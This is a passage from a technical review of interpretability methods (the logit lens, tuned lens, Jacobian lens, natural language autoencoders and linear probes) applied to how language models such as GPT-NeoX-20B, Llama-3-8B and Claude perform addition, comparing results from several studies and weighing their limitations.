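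In GPT-NeoX-20B, the logit lens gives very different results after attention and after the MLPs. On large additions, number tokens receive between 87% and 99% of the probability after attention at layers 9, 12, 14 and 21. The first operand is the top token after attention at some layer on 49% of these prompts, and the second on 45%, in both cases around layer 21 on average. After the MLPs, neither operand appears among the top predictions at any layer.

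The correct sum instead develops in the readouts after the MLPs. For small additions, it emerges as early as layer 26 and settles into first place around layers 32 to 34. For large additions, it appears around layers 35 to 40, but no number, correct or not, ranks first until layer 44. For large subtractions, which the model gets right more often than large additions, a number can rank first as early as layer 36.

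In GPT-2 XL, the readouts after attention and after the MLPs look similar. Number tokens appear from the first layers, but the paper does not take this as a sign that the model has recognised the task, because the model has hardly processed the context by then. Operands appear after both kinds of module. The top-ranked number gets numerically closer to the correct sum in the middle and later layers, then moves away before the end.

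The paper concludes that in a model with good arithmetic, attention brings in the operands and MLPs combine them, and that GPT-2 XL lacks this division of work. Two models are too few to show that the division explains the difference in ability, especially since GPT-NeoX-20B has about 13 times as many parameters and a different training set. The architectures also differ in a way that affects this comparison. GPT-2 XL passes the result of attention to the MLP in the same layer, while GPT-NeoX-20B computes both outputs in parallel from the same state and then adds them.

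GPT-NeoX-20B runs attention and the MLP in parallel, so no part of the model takes the sum after attention alone as input. Reading that sum may still show what attention adds, but the contrast with the readout after the MLP could come from the parallel design and have little to do with arithmetic. Comparing several sizes of one model family, with the same architecture and training data but different accuracy, would be a better test.

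Baeumel and colleagues also argue that GPT-NeoX-20B treats addition somewhat like a function, with one operand as an explicit argument and the other present only implicitly. Their evidence is that in 64% of cases only one of the two operands ever became the top token after attention. However, an operand can be present without being the top token, so this result may reflect the limits of the lens more than how the model adds.

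### One sum in gemma-2b

In *Logit Prisms*, Nguyễn (2024) applied direct logit attribution to the digits 0 to 9 for a single prompt, "7+2=", in gemma-2b, an 18-layer model. The MLP in layer 16, counting from 1, contributes much more to "9" than to any other digit. No other component separates the correct digit from the rest by such a wide margin.

Nguyễn then divided this MLP's contribution among its 16,384 neurons, most of which are inactive on this prompt. The most active ones have recognisable patterns across the ten digits. One neuron separates odd digits from even ones, another raises 7, and a third lowers 7. The contributions of two others rise and fall like a sine wave. No single neuron strongly favours "9", but their contributions add up to a peak there. For example, a neuron that favours odd digits can narrow the candidates to five, and a neuron that lowers 7 can remove one of those.

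These patterns depend on the digits' output vectors as well as the neurons. Each neuron writes along a fixed direction, so it can separate odd from even digits only if their output vectors differ along that direction.

The result covers only one easy sum, which the model may have seen many times in training. It also does not show at which layer "9" first becomes the top-ranked token in the accumulated state. The layer that contributes most to "9" may add to a lead it already had, or help it overtake a token that ranked higher after earlier layers.

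### Comparing the results

The table gives layer numbers as printed in the papers. The share of depth is the number of completed blocks divided by the total. Yan's figures are ranges because that paper's layer numbering is uncertain by one.

| Source | Model | Layers | Prompt | Metric | Answer visible at | Share of depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamidanna and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 32 | A+B+C | Correct token in top 3 | about 24 | 78% |
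| Yan | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 32 | Two three-digit numbers | Correct token first ranks top | 23 at the earliest, 30 most often | 72–75%, 94–97% |
| Baeumel and colleagues | GPT-NeoX-20B | 44 | Addition up to 99 | Rank of correct token | 26, top at 32–34 | 59%, 73–77% |
| Baeumel and colleagues | GPT-NeoX-20B | 44 | Addition up to 520 | Rank and probability of correct token | 35–40, number on top at 44 | 80–91%, 100% |
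| Baeumel and colleagues | GPT-2 XL | 48 | Addition up to 520 | Distance of top number from correct sum | never | – |
| Nguyễn | gemma-2b | 18 | "7+2=" | Contribution of one MLP | 16 | 89% |

The answer becomes visible in roughly the last 30% of the model's layers, except for small addition problems in GPT-NeoX-20B. Differences of a few layers between the rows mean little because the studies defined "visible" differently. It can mean that the correct token is in the top three or that it ranks first in the whole vocabulary.

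The studies also summarise their prompts differently. Yan finds the first successful layer for each prompt, while Baeumel and colleagues average the correct token's rank over all prompts in a set, including those the model gets wrong. GPT-NeoX-20B gets 21% of large additions wrong, and on these prompts the correct token does not rank first even at the last layer. If it ranked tenth on these prompts and first on the rest, its average rank would be 2.9. Including failed prompts can therefore make the answer seem to appear at a later layer than it does on successful prompts.

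What the token stands for also matters. For sums up to 520, GPT-NeoX-20B must choose among several hundred numbers, whereas for "7+2=", Nguyễn compares only ten digits. The answer may also be the highest-ranked number for several layers while an unrelated token still ranks above it. Baeumel and colleagues partly separate these issues by measuring how far the highest-ranked numbers are from the correct sum. This error drops noticeably after attention at layer 28 on large additions, so the readout has roughly the right magnitude well before any number ranks first in the readouts after the MLPs.

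The lens also varies between papers. nostalgebraist normalised the states but left out the learned gains. The formula in Yan's paper multiplies the raw state by the unembedding matrix, and Baeumel and colleagues describe applying the output layer but don't mention normalisation. Of these differences, only leaving out the gains can change which token ranks first in a Llama model.

### What the lens misses and what it adds

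The lens can miss information that the state holds in other directions, as with the rotated states in the earlier worked example. In GPT-NeoX-20B, for example, the operator "+" is the top token in the readout after attention at layer 37 on large additions, with an average probability of 99%. Baeumel and colleagues also replaced the layer 14 attention output at the final position with the output from a matching subtraction, such as "78 - 62" in place of "78 + 62". This lowered the probability of the correct sum by more than 30%. Information about the operator had therefore reached the final position and affected the answer 23 layers before it appeared in the readout.

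Even the last layer's state can hold a correct answer that the readout does not show. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (*The Shape of Addition*, 2026) had Qwen3-4B add three ten-digit numbers and trained simple probes on the states from which the model produced each digit. Probes on the same state could recover both the correct digit and the digit the model produced. At the last layer, the lens is the model's own readout, so it ranks the wrong digit first whenever the model makes a mistake.

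The opposite error is to read out a token that plays no part in the computation. Some token always has the highest logit, even if the state doesn't represent any token. In GPT-NeoX-20B, the fragment "answ" appears after attention at layer 43 on 89% of large additions, with an average probability of 78%. Baeumel and colleagues suggest that it might prompt the final MLP to raise the probability of the sum. But the word "using", which has no obvious role in subtraction, appears at layer 39 on 98% of large subtractions, with an average probability of 99%. Neither token remains prominent after the MLP in the same layer. Removing the direction for "answ" from the state and checking whether the answer changes would test the suggestion about that token.

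A readout of the correct answer can also be misleading. Suppose part of the state at block 24 points towards "77", a later layer cancels that part, and another layer writes "77" again using different information. The lens would show the right answer at block 24, but removing that part of the state there would not change the output. Oskin found that contributions to a logit largely cancel in models trained on ordinary text, which suggests this could happen in practice.

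### What a late rise can mean

On an arithmetic prompt, the answer's probability under the lens often stays near zero for most of the model and then rises within a few layers. Some of this suddenness comes from the softmax, which can turn steady growth in the answer's logit lead into a sharp rise in probability. Suppose 999 other number tokens all have the same logit, every other token has negligible probability, and the answer's lead over the other numbers grows by 1 in each layer. The answer's probability is 5% when its lead is 4, 52% three layers later, and 96% three layers after that.

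When the logit difference itself rises late, the model may be doing the addition late, with the state containing 42 and 35 through the middle layers until a late MLP combines them and writes "77". Or the model may have represented 77 much earlier, in directions the readout does not use, and the late layers translate it into the output vector. In both cases the last blocks add the answer's advantage, so it appears in r(l) and not in the lens at layer l.

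Translation still requires large updates. A layer can only add to the state, so to replace one vector with another, it has to add the difference between them. Turning a vector by 90° takes an update about 1.4 times as long as the vector. Large updates in late layers, such as those Lombardo and colleagues measured on ordinary text, are therefore compatible with either explanation.

For Llama-3-8B, several results suggest that translation accounts for at least part of the delay. The operands have reached the final position by block 16, according to ablations by Mamidanna and colleagues, so moving them there does not explain the delay from block 16 to block 24. Yan's probes identify the sum from about layer 19, although a probe can do part of the addition itself. The two heads in blocks 26 and 28 also appear to rewrite an answer that the state already contains. These results do not rule out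 that MLPs between blocks 16 and 24 are still computing the answer.

The results for GPT-NeoX-20B point somewhat more towards computation. Large sums become visible about ten layers later than small ones, whereas one might expect similar depths if the delay came only from translating a finished sum. Baeumel and colleagues suggest that the model may use different mechanisms for easy and hard sums. But the large sums also have more competing number tokens and a higher error rate, and either could delay the average curve even if the mechanism were the same.

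A task with an extra step gives a clearer case of late computation. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) gave Gemma-2 9B, a model with 42 layers, 16 examples of a false rule such as "1+1=3", under which the answer to "3+3=" is "7" instead of "6". The study compared the lens logits of both answers with those from prompts that use ordinary addition. The curves diverge noticeably only after layer 25. After layer 38, the lead of "6" over "7" falls sharply under the false rule but not under the ordinary one. This matches the study's separate finding that two heads in layer 39 contribute strongly to adding the extra 1. The lens alone could not show that the late change was a new calculation, because the same curve could appear if the model had computed 7 earlier and only later converted it to a form the lens can read.

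## Lenses that correct for differences between layers

The logit lens can miss an answer that a middle layer represents in different directions than the last layer does. The tuned lens and the Jacobian lens try to correct for this by multiplying the state by a matrix before the readout. They obtain the matrix in different ways, so a readout of "77" at a middle layer would mean something different for each lens. Natural language autoencoders replace the readout with a language model that describes the state in words.

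### The tuned lens

In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), Belrose and colleagues give each layer its own matrix A(l) and its own fixed vector c(l), called a bias. The score of a token is then

z_l(t) = w(t) · (A(l) h(l) + c(l)) / σ

where σ is the root mean square of the mapped state. Training adjusts A(l) and c(l) until the resulting probabilities are as close as possible to the model's final ones. The model itself does not change.

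A tuned lens is therefore a kind of probe that uses the model's own predictions as labels, and like other probes it could add two operands, a and b, that the model has stored but not added. For example, a map could give each number token t the score 2t(a + b) − t², which is highest when t = a + b. For 42 and 35, "77" scores 5,929, while "76" and "78" both score 5,928. The first term is linear in the operands and the second is the same for every prompt, so a matrix and a bias can compute the score as long as the output vectors of number tokens vary with t and t² along some directions. A map trained on ordinary text is unlikely to learn this, because few passages contain sums. Training on arithmetic prompts would make this more likely.

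Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, compared lenses on Anthropic's Claude models and also found that the tuned lens tends to skip ahead to the output. One of their prompts requires the model to think of Mars before it answers "red". In measurements at 25 evenly spaced layers, the tuned lens ranks "red" first from 38% of the model's depth onwards, and "Mars" appears only at lower ranks. They suggest that the lens picks up early signs of what kind of token the answer will be, then gives the most likely token of that kind at every later layer.

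This objection matters less for "42+35=" than for a problem with several steps, because a single addition has no intermediate result to skip. The difficulty with "42+35=" is that reading out "77" at an early layer would show only that the answer can be decoded there, which a trained probe can also show.

Much of the correction may also not depend on the prompt. In the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5's layers, the tuned lens's matrix is close to the identity, and the tuned lens differs from the logit lens almost entirely because of its bias. The bias is the same for every prompt, so it can make common words more likely, but it cannot by itself favour "77" after "42+35=" and "17" after "9+8=".

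### The Jacobian lens

The method that Gurnee and colleagues propose instead, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, does not learn to match any output. It uses the effect that a small change in an intermediate state has on the model's final states. The Jacobian is the matrix that describes this effect: the entry in row i and column j is the amount by which entry i of a final state changes per unit change in entry j of h(l). For each layer, they average this matrix over many positions and texts:

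J(l) = average of ∂h_s(L) / ∂h_p(l)

Here p is the position of the intermediate state, and s is the same position or any later one. The average covers 1,000 passages of 128 tokens, sampled from text similar to the model's training data. The score of a token is then

z_l(t) = w(t) · J(l) h(l) / σ

with σ again the root mean square of the mapped state. If J(l) is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, this is exactly the formula for the logit lens.

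The identity matrix appears here because each layer adds to the state. The last state at a position is h(l) + r(l), where r(l) is everything the remaining blocks add, so its Jacobian is

I + ∂r(l)/∂h(l)

The logit lens keeps the first term and omits the second, which describes how the remaining blocks respond to the state. The J-lens includes an average of that response, as well as the state's effect on later positions through attention.

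This kind of lens can correct the readout in the earlier example with rotated states, where a middle layer represented 77 as (−1, 0, 5) and the direct readout gave "78". Suppose the later layers always rotate such states back by a quarter turn, from (x, y, z) to (y, −x, z). The Jacobian is then the same rotation, and applying it gives (0, 1, 5), for which "77" ranks first.

Applying the correction to the token's vector instead of the state gives the same result, since w(t) · J(l) h(l) equals J(l)ᵀw(t) · h(l), where ᵀ means the transpose. The vector J(l)ᵀw(t) is the token's J-lens direction at layer l. In the example, the J-lens direction for "77" is (−10, 0, 0), which is perpendicular to the output vector of "77", (0, 10, 0), and equal to the output vector of "78".

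| Lens | Vector that goes to the readout | Source of the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | h(l) | none |
| Tuned lens | A(l) h(l) + c(l) | training to match the model's final probabilities |
| J-lens | J(l) h(l) | average effect of small changes on final states |

A readout of "77" under the J-lens is better evidence that the model has added the numbers than the same readout under a tuned lens trained on sums. J(l) is an average over ordinary text, computed without arithmetic labels, so it probably cannot do the addition itself. But that average may poorly describe what the later layers do on arithmetic prompts. If those layers transform number states differently after an equals sign, the J-lens will mostly miss it.

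The J-lens is also worse than the tuned lens at showing when a state starts to favour the next token. When Gurnee and colleagues compared each lens's probabilities with the model's final ones, the tuned lens was closest at every depth, as its training would suggest. The J-lens was furthest away through most of the network, behind even the uncorrected logit lens. They don't regard this as a defect, because they designed the J-lens to show what a state disposes the model to say at some point, not necessarily next.

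### What the average Jacobian measures

Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, analyse the J-lens mathematically. (The first author is not the Yan who studied addition in Llama-3.) They treat the average of the present and future final states as a function f of the intermediate state h. The Jacobian at one state gives the best linear approximation to f near that state. Over the whole range of states, the best linear approximation is the least-squares one, whose slope is

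W = Cov(f(h), h) Cov(h)⁻¹

where Cov stands for covariance. By an identity of the statistician Charles Stein, the average Jacobian equals W if the states follow a Gaussian distribution.

The function f(x) = x³ shows when the average derivative equals the least-squares slope and when it doesn't. Its derivative is 3x². If x has a standard normal distribution, the average derivative and the least-squares slope are both 3. If x is only ever −1 or 1, the average derivative is still 3, but the least-squares line passes through both points and has a slope of 1. On Qwen3-8B, Yan and colleagues found that the errors from curvature and from non-Gaussian states both shrink towards the last layer. This would help explain why J-lens readouts are mostly noise in the first third of the Claude models.

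This analysis treats the future output as a function of one state, although the output also depends on the states at other positions. Under that simplification, the J-lens approximates the best linear prediction of the final states from the current position onward, apart from a constant. This makes it look closer to the tuned lens than Gurnee and colleagues suggest, since least squares also relies on correlations. But suppose the output is x + v, where v belongs to another position and tends to rise with x. The derivative with respect to x is 1, but a fitted line has a steeper slope because it also reflects the correlation between x and v. A Jacobian excludes such correlations, so the two lenses can differ even when every state is Gaussian.

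Yan and colleagues also measured which pairs of positions contribute most to the average. The largest Jacobians link a position to itself or its neighbours, or involve a few positions that affect or depend on many others. They then rebuilt the lens from selected pairs and counted the combinations of layer and position where an intermediate concept ranked in the top ten. The table gives the average count per prompt for order-of-operations problems.

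| Position pairs in the average | Average count |
|---|---|
| All | 12.82 |
| Strongest 10% | 18.26 |
| Strongest 1% | 11.82 |
| Same position only | 12.75 |
| All except same position | 6.24 |

Using only the effect of a state on its own position gives almost the same count as using all pairs. This same-position effect is also the only one that matters for the answer token at the final position. But the counts cover every position in the prompt, so they don't show how often a result was visible at the final one. They also come from a single model, and Yan and colleagues describe the work as unfinished.

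The J-lens averages over future outputs, which could make its readouts harder to interpret for models that write one digit at a time. The residual stream at the end of "42+36=" might contribute to the second digit as well as the first. The J-lens could then show "8" alongside "7", even though only "7" is the answer token at that point.

### Arithmetic under the J-lens

An experiment by Gurnee and colleagues shows a calculation at a position where the model does not output the answer. They told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". At the token "ook" in "crookedly", the J-lens first shows "arithmetic" and "math", then "nine" in later layers, then "seven", and in the last layers "edly", the next token of the sentence.

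The model can therefore hold the result of a calculation in its residual stream while it prepares to output something else. The experiment does not show when an answer becomes aligned with its output vector after an equals sign, because "seven" is never the next token in this prompt. The correction made little difference to the number words, since the logit lens also shows "nine" and "seven" on this prompt. It only fails to show the earlier "arithmetic" and "math".

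Over many such trials, the result of the calculation reached the top five somewhere in the copied sentence 95% of the time. This fell to 72% when the model also had to concentrate on an unrelated topic such as citrus fruits. These rates are not comparable with success rates at a single answer position, because the result could appear at any token.

The best example at an answer position is the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", which Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answers with 49. The intermediate results are 21 and 42. At the final position, all three numbers are missing from the J-lens readouts for roughly the first third of the layers, then their ranks rise together. "21" reaches first place at about 71% of depth, "42" at about 79%, and "49" only in the last few layers. With 25 sampled layers, 71% and 79% are only two steps apart, so the order is more certain than the exact depths.

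Gurnee and colleagues tested this order by replacing the intermediate values. To replace 21 with another value, they averaged the states from many prompts in which the first sum was 21, did the same for prompts in which it had the other value, and added the difference to the state at one layer. The answer changed to match the new value when they did this at about 71% of depth, but not at earlier or later layers. Replacing 42 worked at about 79%, and replacing 49 worked only in the last few layers.

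In this example, the answer appears late at least partly because the model computes it late. If the model had found 49 early and only translated it late, changing 42 at 79% of depth should have had no effect. This conclusion does not apply to "42+35=", because the model needs only one addition there and does not have to wait for an earlier result. In Llama-3-8B, the final position's state already determines the sum from about halfway through the model, according to Yan's replacement experiments.

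Gurnee and colleagues also tested the prompt on Claude Sonnet 4.5 by swapping the J-lens direction of one number for that of another at every token position in the upper half of the layers. Replacing 42 with 63 changed the top answer to 70, which is 63+7. Replacing 21 with 63 changed it to 133, which is 63×2+7. The model was therefore doing further arithmetic on the new numbers, and the swaps were not simply pushing it to output a particular token. It also represented the multiplication as "doubled", and swapping this for "tripled" changed the answer to 70, which is 21×3+7.

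The results were different for the numbers given in the prompt. Exchanging 4 or 17 for another number had almost no effect, and exchanging 7 raised the probability of the matching answer without making it the top prediction. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the first addition happens outside the directions the J-lens can identify. That addition is the step most like "42+35=", so the J-lens may show the result of a simple sum but not how the model reached it.

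Another of their experiments supports this. They exchanged items in short prompts about countries, months, animals and numbers, and counted how often the model gave the answer for the new item. It did so in 42 of 48 trials for countries and in none of 48 for number words. The experiment doesn't show whether the model handles small numbers in some other part of the state or represents them in the same part but in directions that differ from the J-lens directions of the number words.

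Gurnee and colleagues used the J-lens to examine features involved in adding two numbers below 100. These features are recurring patterns that a separate network learned while imitating the model's MLP layers. One feature is active when the sum ends in 95. It responds to directions for numbers ending in 5 and for numbers whose last two digits are close to 95, and it writes a direction that raises numbers ending in 95 and lowers their competitors. The feature appears to combine a rough estimate of the sum with the sum's exact last digit. If so, the state contains partial information about the sum before it contains the sum itself, and a lens might show several nearby numbers at that stage.

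Gurnee and colleagues also compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts, one of which tests the order of operations. The J-lens found the intermediate results more reliably than the other two on every set, and they describe its lead over the logit lens on the order of operations as substantial. However, they chose intermediate results that differed from the model's next token. The comparison therefore shows that the J-lens is better at finding an intermediate result, such as 21 in a calculation that gives 49, but it doesn't show whether the J-lens is better at finding the answer.

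### Changing the output through each direction

In the rotation example, adding the J-lens direction for "77" to the middle state would raise the final score of "77", while adding the output vector for "77" would not. Real models can do the opposite at the final position. *MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) tested both directions in Gemma-3-4B-it, a Google model with 34 layers and states of 2,560 numbers.

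For 203 words in Gemma, the average cosine between a word's J-lens direction and its output vector was 0.06 at layer 8, 0.31 at layer 20, 0.51 at layer 27 and 0.79 at layer 33. Even 0.06 is about three times the standard deviation of the cosine between random vectors of this size. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the average over the whole vocabulary reached about 0.7 at 58% of depth, where Gemma's was still about 0.3. The two directions may therefore converge faster in some models than in others, although the sets of words also differed.

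Zahedi and colleagues then pushed the final position's state towards a word other than the right answer by adding a vector with the same norm as the state. The table gives the first layer from which this word became the top prediction for at least 90% of prompts.

| Task | Push along output vector | Push along J-lens direction |
|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 7 | 28 |
| Product to company | 6 | 30 |
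| Word to antonym | 7 | 22 |
| English to French | 8 | 27 |

At the layers where the output vector worked best, it succeeded on every prompt, while the J-lens direction succeeded on at most 7%. Random directions never succeeded on more than 4%. Zahedi and colleagues explain that a vector added along the output vector passes through the remaining layers almost unchanged. The J-lens direction represents something that later layers usually turn into the word, but at the final position those layers have little left to compute. The average over future positions is probably another reason, because part of a J-lens direction may serve to influence later tokens, and the final position has none after it.

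None of these four tasks involves arithmetic. If sums behave the same way, an answer that the model wrote along its output vector a quarter of the way through the layers would still be there at the end. Low logit lens scores in the middle layers would then mean that the state contains little of that vector so far, not that the vector is present but later layers turn it away and back again. The state could still contain the sum in some other form.

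A successful push towards "77" would not show that the model normally writes its answer that early, because the push can create a much stronger alignment than occurs naturally. Adding a vector that is as long as the state and at right angles to it gives the new state a cosine of 0.71 with that vector, whereas the 73° angle Guda measured at the last layer corresponds to a cosine of 0.29.

At the token that names a country or product, J-lens directions worked better than output vectors. Swapping one country for another at layer 20 produced the new country's capital for 73% of pairs with J-lens directions and 2% with output vectors. For antonyms and translations, neither worked more than 7% of the time. The J-lens ranked these words poorly at their own tokens, especially words with many meanings. Zahedi and colleagues attribute this to averaging over contexts. Number tokens may have the same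 problem, because a "7" in Gemma can be part of a price, a date or a page number, and an average over all these uses may capture little of its role in a sum.

*MicroLens* also shows why a J-lens readout needs an intervention to support it. For questions such as "What is the capital of the state that contains Dallas?", the J-lens shows "Texas" both at the city's token and at the answer position. Swapping the state or country at the city's token can redirect the answer in 92–98% of cases, but the model does not use the same information at the answer position. Without the interventions on Claude, we could not rule out that the information behind the "21" and "42" readouts was also unused.

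In a separate test on questions that require retrieval or several steps, the J-lens showed answers only a layer or two earlier than the logit lens. If the difference were as small in Llama-3-8B, it would explain little of the roughly ten-layer gap between Yan's probes and the logit lens.

### Descriptions in words

A lens can only rank tokens, so it cannot distinguish a state that represents "77 is the sum" from one that represents "77 is an operand". Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two language models to translate states into text and back. The verbaliser V takes a state and writes a description of it. The reconstructor R takes only the description and tries to recover the state. Training minimises the average of

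‖h − R(V(h))‖²

so a description scores well if it contains what the reconstructor needs.

The verbaliser and the reconstructor both start as copies of the model under study, although the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one the state comes from. Because an untrained verbaliser produces nonsense when given a state, both first learn from summaries of the text that led to each state. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbaliser for descriptions from which the reconstructor can accurately rebuild the state. The resulting autoencoders recover 60–80% of the variance in the states.

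This training doesn't require the descriptions to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that they often contain false details but get the general theme right, for example by naming the wrong king from the right dynasty. This is a serious weakness for arithmetic, because a description that gives the right kind of calculation but the wrong number is of little use.

An independent user informally tested the released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B on multiplication. The autoencoder works on layer 20 of the model's 28. Qwen answers "7 multiplied by 24" with 168, producing one digit per forward pass. The autoencoder's descriptions contained multiplication problems other than 7×24. The description for the first digit contained 9×12 = 108, which also starts with 1. The one for the second digit contained 2×8 = 16, whose second digit is also 6, and the one for the third contained 12×14 = 168.

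Across all the problems, the digit in the relevant place matched the one Qwen wrote in 90.5% of cases. Shuffling the descriptions reduced this to 15%, which is above the 10% expected if all digits were equally common, because some digits appear in products more often than others. The logit lens gave the same digits almost no probability at layer 20. These figures combine all the digits of each answer, but only the first digit comes from the last position of the original prompt. For later digits, Qwen already has the earlier ones in its context.

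The verbaliser began as a copy of Qwen and can multiply, so it could calculate the digit from a layer-20 state that contains only the operands. The high match therefore does not prove that Qwen has computed the digit by that layer. A linear probe on the same kind of state recovered the digit only about half the time, which suggests that the verbaliser does some further computation. It might be multiplying, or it might only be decoding a digit that the state represents in a form too complicated for a linear probe.

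Qwen's mistakes partly test whether the verbaliser calculates the answer itself. In 137 cases where Qwen wrote a wrong digit, the description contained that digit 88 times and the correct digit once. The verbaliser was therefore not ignoring what Qwen had done and solving the problem correctly on its own. But the verbaliser, as a copy of Qwen, might make the same mistakes when it starts from the same operands, so it could still be finishing the calculation. Some cases also had an earlier wrong digit in the context, which could affect both models.

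Editing the descriptions gave weaker results. The user replaced the digit in a description, converted the new text back into a state, and put that state into Qwen. The output changed to the intended digit in only about 5% of cases, less often than picking a digit at random would achieve. Larger changes in the same direction usually made the output incoherent before it produced the intended digit. In contrast, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed a planned rhyme in Claude Opus 4.6 from "rabbit" to "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

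The edits may have failed because the digit in the description came partly from the verbaliser. The reconstructor could also be losing details that later layers need, or layer 20 could be too early. In patching experiments on Qwen multiplication, the digit became fixed mainly between layers 20 and 24. Training a verbaliser from a model that cannot multiply would help separate these explanations. If its descriptions still contained Qwen's digits, the multiplication must have happened in Qwen.

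## Trained probes: what can be decoded before the answer is readable

A lens decodes a middle layer with the model's own output vectors, with or without a correction, whereas a linear probe learns its own directions from labelled examples. The probe can therefore find a sum in directions that the readout does not use, but it may also find a sum that the model has not computed.

### Training and testing a probe

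Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the state at block 20 distinguishes the sums from 500 to 509. They run the model on several thousand problems with these sums, save the final position's state at that block, and label each state with its sum. The model's weights stay fixed. The probe gives each sum t a score

s(t) = v(t) · h + b(t)

where v(t) is a vector with as many entries as the state and b(t) is a single number. The softmax turns the ten scores into probabilities, and training adjusts v(t) and b(t) to make the correct labels more probable. The researcher then measures accuracy on problems that were not in the training set, and repeats the procedure at every layer.

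If v(t) equaled w(t) and b(t) were zero, the probe would rank the ten sums exactly as the logit lens does. But training can set v(t) to any vector, so the probe tests whether some set of directions separates the sums, while the lens tests only the directions the final readout uses. Random guessing among the ten sums would give 10% accuracy.

A regression probe outputs a single score and is trained to bring it as close as possible to the number itself. Researchers often report the probe's R², the share of the variation in the labels that its predictions account for.

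High accuracy on the training problems means little, because states in Llama-3-8B have 4,096 entries and a linear probe trained on 800 problems can usually fit any labels, even random ones. Accuracy on held-out problems can also mislead. Only 501 ordered pairs of non-negative integers add up to 500, and a random split will put many of them in the training set in one order and the test set in the other, such as 123+377 and 377+123. If the two states are similar, the probe may identify the pair without decoding the sum. Keeping both orders on the same side of the split avoids this.

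### Four stages in Llama-3-8B-Instruct

In *Addition in Four Movements*, Yan trained separate probes at each of the model's 32 layers, using the state at the final space of prompts such as "Calculate: 42+35 = ". The paper divides the model's processing into four stages, using probes as evidence for the first three and the logit lens for the last.

| Stage | What Yan tested | Method | Layers as printed | Result |
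|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula structure | a+b, b+a or a+a, where a is the larger number | Probe | 10 for two-digit numbers, 14 for four-digit ones | Accuracy peaks, at nearly 100% for four digits |
| Sums and carries | The sum, among ten neighbouring values; a carry in each column | Probe | Steep rise from 14–16, high by 19 | Nearly 100% |
| Result digits | Hundreds, tens and units of the sum | Probe | After 28 | High and stable, against 10% by chance |
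| Output | Whether the correct token ranks first | Logit lens | 23–31 | First happens at layer 30 for 45.4% of problems |

The structure probe mostly tests whether the first operand is the larger one. Its training data contained 5,000 examples each of a+b and b+a but only 72 of a+a, so a probe that misclassified every double would still be right more than 99% of the time on data in these proportions. Yan trained it on two-digit numbers and it also worked on four-digit ones, which shows that the comparison carries over to longer operands.

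The final position therefore contains some information about the operands by layer 14, slightly before the two blocks where Mamidanna and colleagues found that attention is necessary. Attention before those blocks may bring in information that the model does not need.

For sums, accuracy stays near chance up to layer 8, rises slowly, jumps at about layer 16 and levels off near 100% from layer 19. The jump coincides with the arrival of the operands, which a linear probe might be able to add by itself. But if the probe alone were computing the sum, accuracy should level off as soon as the operands arrive. The delay until layer 19 suggests that the MLPs in between make the sum easier to read, though the delay is only two or three layers.

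The carry probes are weaker evidence of computation. The units column produces a carry when its two digits add up to at least 10, so a linear probe that can read both digits needs only a sum and a threshold. The other carries work the same way, with thresholds of 100 for the last two digits and 1,000 for the whole numbers. A carry probe can therefore succeed even if the state contains only the operands. Accuracy for the hundreds carry drops noticeably after layer 20, which Yan attributes to later layers partly obscuring information that the model no longer needs.

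The result digits probably do not form a later stage than the sums. A probe that distinguishes 505 from 506 in effect decodes the units digit, and Yan's sum probes did this almost perfectly at layer 19. The digit probes took until layer 28 to do as well, but they were trained on much less data, with 1,000 problems in all compared with 400 for each sum. Their task was also harder because it involved recognising a units digit across sums of all sizes. Training them on more problems would show whether the delay comes from the model or from the training data.

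Yan also applied the addition probe for the hundreds digit to subtraction and multiplication. The results section gives peak accuracies above 80% for multiplication and 60–70% for subtraction, but the discussion gives about 90% for both, with subtraction slightly higher. Both sets of figures are far above chance, so the model seems to represent result digits in a partly shared form across operations. Yan reports a broadly similar order of stages in Mistral-7B-Instruct.

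### Digits and whole values

Other probing studies suggest that models represent numbers digit by digit. Levy and Geva (2025), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, gave Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B the numbers from 1 to 2,000 without any calculation and trained probes on the state at each number's last token. Their circular probes map a state to two coordinates. For a number with the digit d in a given place, training moves the result towards the point

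(cos(2πd/10), sin(2πd/10))

so that the ten digits lie on a circle, 36° apart. The angle then gives the digit, and each decimal place has its own probe.

Averaged over layers 3 and up, the probes recovered every digit of 91% of held-out numbers in Llama and 92% in Mistral. When Levy and Geva instead put the whole value on one circle with 2,000 positions, accuracy was at most about 1%. This comparison is partly unfair, because neighbouring numbers on that circle are only 0.18° apart, so the probe has to be 200 times as precise. The results for bases 9 and 11 are more convincing, because their digits are spaced about as widely as those in base 10, but accuracy was only 7–12%.

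The model's mistakes show a similar pattern. In Levy and Geva's example, 132+238+324+139 = 833, a model is more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 831 or 834. The likely errors resemble the right answer as a string, although 831 and 834 are closer in value. When Llama-3-8B added seven numbers, most of its wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10 or 100. With four to eight operands, about 80% of wrong answers had only one wrong digit. A model that added values along a number line with some noise would usually miss by a small amount.

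Some of these errors could be carrying mistakes. In the example, the units digits add up to 23, and carrying 1 instead of 2 gives 823. A carrying mistake cannot explain 633, because the hundreds digits alone add up to 7. Both errors still suggest that the model handles the columns at least partly separately.

Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, reached a different conclusion using addition problems with numbers of two to ten digits. In two LLaMA-2 models and Mistral-7B, they trained linear regressions to predict the logarithm of each operand and, at the last token of the prompt, the logarithm of the model's own answer. The predictions correlated strongly with the true values at all layers, but fewer than half came within 1% of them.

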